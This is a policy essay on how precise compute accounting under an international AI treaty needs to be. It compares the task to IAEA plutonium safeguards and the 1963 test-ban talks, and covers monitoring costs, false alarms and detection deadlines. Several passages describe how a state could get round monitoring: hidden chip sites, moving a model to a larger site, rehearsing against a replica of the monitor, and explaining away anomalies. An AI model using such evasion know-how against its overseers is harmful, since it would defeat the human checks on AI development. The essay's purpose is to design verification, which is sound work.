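The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its tolerance on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, the IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms. Its inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much from a facility between two inventories, so the tolerable error is an absolute amount of material rather than a percentage.

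To detect diversion, inspectors add the plutonium that arrived during a period to the amount present at the start, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount present at the end. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for. It should be zero at a facility that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, almost always has some material unaccounted for because every measurement contains an error. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent in such a plant's material balance, a figure it set in the 1970s from operating experience.

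Whether 1 percent is accurate enough depends on the size of the plant. A small German plant at Karlsruhe produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). The Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported that Japan's Rokkasho plant, which had not yet opened, was designed to recover up to 8 tons a year. The table assumes that each plant closes its books once a year.

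| Plant | Plutonium a year | One standard error (1%) | Smallest diversion reliably detected | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg | 1.2 |
| Rokkasho, at full capacity | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

Accounts with a 1 percent standard error come close to meeting the IAEA's goal at Karlsruhe, but at Rokkasho the same error equals ten significant quantities of plutonium. To detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kilograms) there, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.03 percent. A thief who took 22 grams a day, 0.1 percent of the flow, would have enough for a bomb in a year.

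Balancing the accounts more often helps detect a sudden theft. With monthly accounts at Rokkasho, inspectors could reliably detect the loss of about 22 kilograms of plutonium in any one month, which is still almost three significant quantities. More frequent accounting helps less against a slow diversion if the instruments share a bias, because that error adds up over the year. The measurements at Karlsruhe had such a bias because the operator filtered samples before analyzing them, which left out plutonium in undissolved particles of fuel. Taking more samples in the same way would not have corrected this.

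### What the IAEA did when the goal was out of reach

American officials relaxed or tightened their standard for nuclear tests according to the available instruments. The IAEA kept its 8-kilogram figure and treated it as a goal. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that in 1977 the agency's advisers proposed values for four quantities: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The advisers described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis. A compute treaty would need values for the same four quantities, and its parties would have to decide whether failing to meet them counts as a failure of the treaty.

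The IAEA also looks for evidence outside the accounts, and can seal containers, watch them with cameras and check operating records. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied data from the paper charts that recorded activity in 25 tanks. The operator controlled those charts, but Ehinger and Johnson thought it would have taken great effort to falsify so many consistently. Logs from a data center's chips, network and cooling system could provide a similar check, although software would make them easier to forge consistently than paper charts.

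They also argue that inspectors need to be involved while a plant is still being designed. Under earlier rules, operators had to notify the IAEA only six months before a plant opened, so any recommended equipment had to be installed in a finished building. Meters and network recorders are likewise easier to install in a data center during construction.

The arithmetic of Rokkasho also applies to large data centers. The plant's yearly output is 1,000 times the significant quantity. A data center with 80,000 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed performs about 10^27 FLOP a year, which is 1,000 times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run. A 1 percent error in counting that compute could hide ten prohibited runs a year. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the same error could hide only a tenth of a run.

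A percentage tolerance therefore suits a single declared run, but not the total for a large site or a whole country. For those totals, a treaty needs a fixed allowance of unexplained compute that does not grow with the number of chips a state owns. The allowance would also need regular revision, unlike the 8-kilogram figure, which has been used for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an allowance of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 within two years to give the same protection.

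Plutonium is also easier to inspect because inspectors can weigh what is left at the end of the year, whereas computing operations leave no stock to count. Chips do remain, and like the sealed fuel assemblies, they are separate items with an expected discrepancy of zero, so a good chip inventory can be exact in a way that an operation count cannot. Neither would reveal the theft of a finished model, because someone can copy a model's parameters without removing the original, as a plutonium thief would have to.

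Accurate accounting at declared sites did not protect against secret facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the early IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In the 1990s, the agency responded by examining each country's nuclear activities as a whole. This history suggests that a compute treaty's verification budget should not all go to better meters while hidden chips remain the larger source of error.

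### Detecting a violation in time

Under the doctrine of effective verification, inspectors have to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for other countries to respond, but they do not have to catch every violation. The doctrine therefore sets a deadline for detection as well as a tolerance for missed violations.

The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has prepared everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel. It estimates 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore need to check the most easily converted material most often.

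A model already trained up to the cap is the nearest equivalent to plutonium metal, because its owner only has to continue training. If the permitted run took 90 days, exceeding the cap by 10 percent would take nine more days on the same chips, and doubling the compute would take another 90. Monthly inspections might miss the small excess until it was over, but inspectors would have about three chances to stop the doubling. That schedule fits the doctrine, since the small excess adds so little capability. Monthly inspections fail if the violator can move the model to a larger hidden site and finish faster.

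Late detection is also less useful for AI. Other countries may be able to recover stolen plutonium before anyone builds a weapon, but they could never be sure they had deleted every copy of a model. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that finding a prohibited training run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning." He therefore wants chips that report on their use during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

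### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests show how hard it is to agree on what counts as effective verification. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept and how much spying it would risk. Daley writes that neither came from a technical expert.

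Suppose seismometers picked up 100 ambiguous events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 7 percent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 27 and 53 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. Still, the four extra inspections would have helped much more against a country that needed many tests than against one that needed a single test, and an AI violator may likewise need only one run.

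The negotiators disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, but not underground. The equivalent for compute would be to cap only training runs large enough for outsiders to notice, and to accept that smaller ones can't be controlled.

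Other treaties also suggest that politics influences how strictly countries verify an agreement. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Political conditions during the negotiations explained the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of the exact gap between two treaties.

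Technical work can still narrow the dispute. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ways to verify a ban on all nuclear tests before countries agreed on the 1996 treaty. Daley recommends joint trials for compute monitoring too, run in much shorter cycles and before governments commit to fixed positions.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the superpowers could first ban nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well. They would meanwhile build a network designed for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons and lower the limit as they gained confidence. The parties to a compute treaty could likewise start with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and reduce it to 10^24 as their meters and chip records improved. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the reduction took a little over four years, the final cap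 would allow models as capable as the first cap did at the start.

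## What closer monitoring costs and when to stop

Lowering a cap in stages makes sense only if each gain in accuracy is worth its cost. Published figures cover the cost of equipment fairly well, but hardly any cover the cost of inspectors or lost secrets. No source appears to estimate the cost of reaching a particular accuracy, such as within 30 or 10 percent, so any comparison has to assume how cost and accuracy are related.

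### Equipment, re-running and inspectors

Network taps are devices that copy the traffic on a data center's cables. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the links to the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a data center. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, and optical taps there would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million for the outer taps and $20 million to $150 million for the inner ones. The shortest internal links often use copper, and manufacturers would need at least a year to start producing taps for those.

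Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which gives similar figures for Plan A. The first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

Re-running declared work also takes little compute if inspectors choose segments at random. If a tenth of the segments in a run of 10,000 equal segments are falsely declared, inspectors need to re-run only 29 of them, or 0.3 percent of the run, for about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If a twentieth are false, they need 59, or 0.6 percent, for the same chance.

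Making a run repeatable adds overhead because the software has to perform its additions in a fixed order. In a July 2026 online exchange about compute verification in Plan A, one participant reported that the AI company Thinking Machines puts this overhead at 5 percent, while DeepSeek calls its own minimal. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes cryptographic proofs that would confirm a run without revealing its contents, with a target of single-digit percent training overhead. Inspectors who re-run work also need a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and nobody appears to have published a price for one.

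No one appears to have estimated how many inspectors a compute treaty would need, either. The earlier calculation for finding hidden chips required random samples of 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. If one team could check 20 chips a day for 230 days a year, that would take 13 to 127 teams. Guards would add to the total. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data center and every device they touch.

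Some checks also reduce how much work the chips can do. To check that an operator has not hidden a model in memory, inspectors can fill the memory with random data and test whether all of that data is still there. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of connected servers, and hours if it includes the storage drives. A 30-minute wipe every day would take up 2 percent of a site's working time. Locking the chips' clock speed is one way to get the most accurate power readings, but no one appears to have estimated how much this would slow the chips.

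### Secrets, delay and false alarms

Even reports that give only total compute can reveal valuable information. Daley points out that a series of them may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records may show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitored state also has to consider what its rival could infer from stored data years later, with better AI. If the monitored state withholds data in response, its rival becomes less certain of compliance and demands more access. Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

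In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive inspections to depend on how much it distrusts its rivals and fears AI. Nobody has a reliable price for lost secrets, but one can estimate how fast they might leak. In the July exchange, one participant cited an estimate that physical isolation could cut covert leaks from a re-running site to thousands of bits per second, for less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but copying a one-megabyte file of training code would take a little over two hours.

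The greatest burden of closer monitoring may be the time it takes to develop. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though engineers could probably design and test one device for existing chips in under two years. They add that physical access can often replace missing technology, which saves time but requires a state to give up secrecy. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that early research and government policy could reduce both the costs and the security concerns.

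AI keeps advancing while the parties wait for better instruments. Cutting the error in the compute accounts from 30 to 10 percent denies a violator 0.24 of a doubling. At 3.9 doublings of effective compute a year, unrestrained developers would add that much in about 22 days. A treaty meant to keep every model below a dangerous level should therefore not be delayed for months to get that improvement, unless the parties refuse to sign without it.

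A government could also demand stricter enforcement without buying better instruments, but it would get more false alarms. Inspectors whose measurements have a standard error of 8 percent can reliably detect a 30 percent excess. To catch a 10 percent excess just as reliably, they would have to set the alarm level below the cap. They would then flag 67 percent of honest sites that use their full allowance, or about 135 out of 200.

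### When the next improvement stops paying

The parties should keep tightening the tolerance until the next improvement costs more than the capability it denies is worth. The table uses the estimate that each doubling of compute adds 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that one reading is accurate enough for a factor-of-two tolerance, and that inspectors can improve on that accuracy only by averaging independent readings.

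| Improvement in tolerance | Doublings denied | ECI points denied | Total readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of two to 30% | 0.62 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.24 | 0.7 | 53 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.07 | 0.2 | 202 |

The first improvement takes six extra readings and the last takes 149. For each unit of capability denied, the last requires more than 200 times as many extra readings as the first.

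Returns from closer monitoring fall partly because later steps reduce the counting error by fewer percentage points. Removing one point of error is worth somewhat more when the error is 5 percent than when it is 50 percent, but it costs far more.

New kinds of evidence can reduce the possible excess much more for the money than extra readings. In the power-meter study, re-running the declared work at a known clock speed cut the possible excess from 280 to 41 percent, a reduction of 1.4 doublings and more than twice that in the first row of the table. Accounting for a working chip's overhead reduced the worst-case excess only from 7 to 6 percent, or about 0.01 of a doubling. Drafters should first fund whatever removes the most doublings for its cost, even if it does not make any meter more precise.

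Better monitoring of declared sites also stops being worthwhile once hidden chips become the larger problem. One participant in the July exchange took Plan A's most optimistic estimate, that only 0.1 percent of the world's compute would escape monitoring, and aimed to make secret training at declared sites 1,000 times slower. With any greater slowdown, hidden chips would contribute more to secret training than declared ones. At the plan's median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents out of 200 million, a slowdown of about 130 times would be enough.

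### When danger lies just above the cap

A sudden jump in capability can change the ranking in the table, making the last improvement in accuracy the most valuable. Suppose a model gains an extra 5 ECI points once its training compute passes 1.07 times the cap. A violator can still pass that threshold when the error is 10 percent, so reducing the error from a factor of two to 30 percent still denies only 1.9 points, and reducing it from 30 to 10 percent denies 0.7. Reducing it from 10 to 5 percent keeps the violator below the threshold and denies 5.2 points.

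If the parties know where the jump is, lowering the cap by 3 percent is less burdensome than monitoring more closely. They can then keep the 10 percent tolerance, since 1.1 times the new cap is just below the jump. Honest states would lose 0.04 of a doubling in allowed compute. With a 30 percent tolerance, the parties would have to lower the cap by about 18 percent, and honest states would lose 0.28 of a doubling.

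The parties are more likely to suspect a jump without knowing where it is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between the cap and twice the cap, on a log scale, the three improvements reduce a violator's chance of reaching it by 62, 24 and 7 percentage points. Each improvement then helps less than the one before, just as on a smooth curve. The parties would therefore have good reason to pay for 5 percent accuracy if they had evidence of a jump just above the cap, but little reason if they only suspected that one might exist somewhere.

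### Better meters, a lower cap or a faster response

The parties can protect themselves against the same violation by measuring more accurately, by leaving a guard band between the cap and the dangerous level, or by stopping a violator sooner. We can compare the three with a worked example.

In this example, both sides regard any training run above 2 × 10^24 FLOP as dangerous, so they set the cap low enough that a violator who exploits the full measurement error only just reaches that level. A permitted run takes 90 days, and a violator who continues afterwards uses the same chips. Each side regards monitoring as equivalent to losing 1, 4, 10 or 20 percent of its permitted compute, depending on how accurate the monitoring is. These percentages are invented, and they include every burden of monitoring, from equipment to exposed secrets.

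| Error tolerated | Cap (FLOP) | Assumed cost of monitoring | Allowance after that cost | Time until a continued run exceeds the cap by this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of two | 1.00 × 10^24 | 1% | 0.99 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| 30% | 1.54 × 10^24 | 4% | 1.48 × 10^24 | 27 days |
| 10% | 1.82 × 10^24 | 10% | 1.64 × 10^24 | 9 days |
| 5% | 1.90 × 10^24 | 20% | 1.52 × 10^24 | 4.5 days |

Keeping crude meters and accepting a cap of 10^24, half the dangerous level, costs the least money. Better meters let the parties raise the cap safely. Under these assumptions, they should stop at meters accurate to within 10 percent, where the allowance is largest after subtracting the burden of monitoring. That result depends on how much the parties value their secrets. If they considered monitoring at 10 and 5 percent accuracy as bad as losing 20 and 40 percent of their compute, twice the burden assumed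 here, and the other two burdens stayed the same, they should stop at 30 percent.

Lowering the cap to create a guard band helps only if the danger lies in anyone reaching some absolute level of compute. It does not help a state that mainly fears its rival will get ahead, because a violator who uses twice the cap is one doubling ahead of a state at the cap, wherever the cap is set. Better measurement reduces both dangers.

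The last column shows how fast a response would have to be. Sensors detect training much better than they count its operations, so they could reveal that a supposedly finished run was continuing. If inspectors could always halt the run within 27 days, continued training would add at most 30 percent, even with crude meters. Halting the run wouldn't stop an operator from performing extra operations during the declared 90 days. A violator could also move the model to a site with ten times as many chips, which would cut the 27 days to less than three.

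Wasil and colleagues want warnings to arrive before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even a few days may be too long once AI can rapidly improve itself. A violator might copy its models and research elsewhere just before other countries destroyed its data centers. Plan A relies partly on that threat. Kokotajlo says in the interview that data centers built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, so that neither side can race ahead with the extra chips. Preparing to destroy them may be cheap compared with better meters, but destroying them would cost the entire investment.

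A heavier penalty can also make up for weaker detection. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography that a penalty deters cheating when its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the expected gain. If a 50 percent chance of detection is enough, the permissible standard error for a 30 percent tolerance doubles from 8 to 16 percent. But no realistic penalty would deter a government that expects a decisive and permanent advantage. Cankaya also warns that a state could practice evading a replica of the monitoring system until it was confident of success.

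### Who decides what an anomaly means

One critic of Plan A argues that every instrument in it ultimately depends on human judgment. Someone has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or part of a secret project, and that person may be under great pressure to give a convenient answer. The critic accepts that Plan A's incentives discourage deliberate cheating, because a cheater would lose its newest data centers, but points out that they do not stop an official from explaining away a warning. The critic proposes that officials commit in advance to standards of conduct, such as reporting findings that embarrass their own government.

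In a working paper, Cankaya proposes a procedure for distinguishing malfunctions from cheating. The system deters less if a state can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the treaty. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The parties would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that must end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

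A reader of Cankaya's proposal replied that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any procedure can establish, whoever runs it. Suppose one of 200 sites is cheating, and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching it and a 5 percent chance of flagging each honest site. They will get about 11 alarms, each with about a 9 percent chance of being real. If they cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and accept a drop in detection to 90 percent, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 82 percent.

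With a 30 percent tolerance, the stricter standard requires a standard error of 6 percent instead of 8. Better meters may therefore be worth buying to make accusations more credible, even if the parties don't care about catching smaller violations. Inspectors could get part of this benefit from a second check. If it had the same 95 and 5 percent rates and its errors were independent of those in the first, a site that failed both would have a 64 percent chance of being the cheat.

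Politicians can also exploit the remaining doubt. Daley expects opponents of a treaty to present every conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty. The joint trials he recommends would therefore use scenarios agreed in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty, so that any demand for more access has to be based on tested evidence. A panel would assess the sensitive results, but its findings could settle disputes only while both sides trusted it.

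### The case against perfecting a total

Cankaya doubts that a total FLOP count, or the share of compute used for training, is enough to expose covert AI development. A treaty might require AI systems to reason in a form people can read, or ban their use for fraud and covert influence campaigns. Two data centers could report the same totals even if only one obeyed these rules. Cankaya therefore wants network traffic fingerprints that can identify every individual piece of work, with inspectors checking a random sample.

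The objection is strongest for treaties that regulate how people build and use AI. None of the rules on Cankaya's illustrative list is a compute cap, and inspectors enforcing a compute cap need to know the total. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also gives practical reasons to start with compute. Measuring it is technically feasible, and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Daley defends training compute as a near-term target because a large run needs visible quantities of chips and power and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect training compute to remain a good proxy, partly because of the compute that models use for each answer.

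One proposal in the July exchange would avoid much of the counting by making some data centers unable to train models. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, it could still answer users' questions in text, but sending one full training update for a trillion-parameter model would take about a day. The notes that began the exchange warned that training methods with little communication might be only ten times slower under this limit, so inspectors would also re-run samples of the work. One of the plan's defenders replied that this check would be easy if sites could run only approved models and code, because inspectors would only need to confirm that a program was on the list. The defender accepted that the re-running equipment might leak secrets and that this needed more research.

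Separating research sites from those that serve customers would make an imprecise count much less dangerous. Kokotajlo suggests a domestic rule that would reserve 80 percent of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20 percent for research. If inspectors can check only the combined total, a 10 percent error could hide enough compute to increase research by half. If they can rule out training at the sites that serve customers, the 10 percent error applies only to the research sites and could hide enough to increase research by a tenth.

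The parties would need a tolerance even with a record of every piece of work. Cankaya's standard is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". The working paper includes a question for readers about how large a covert effort would have to be to matter.
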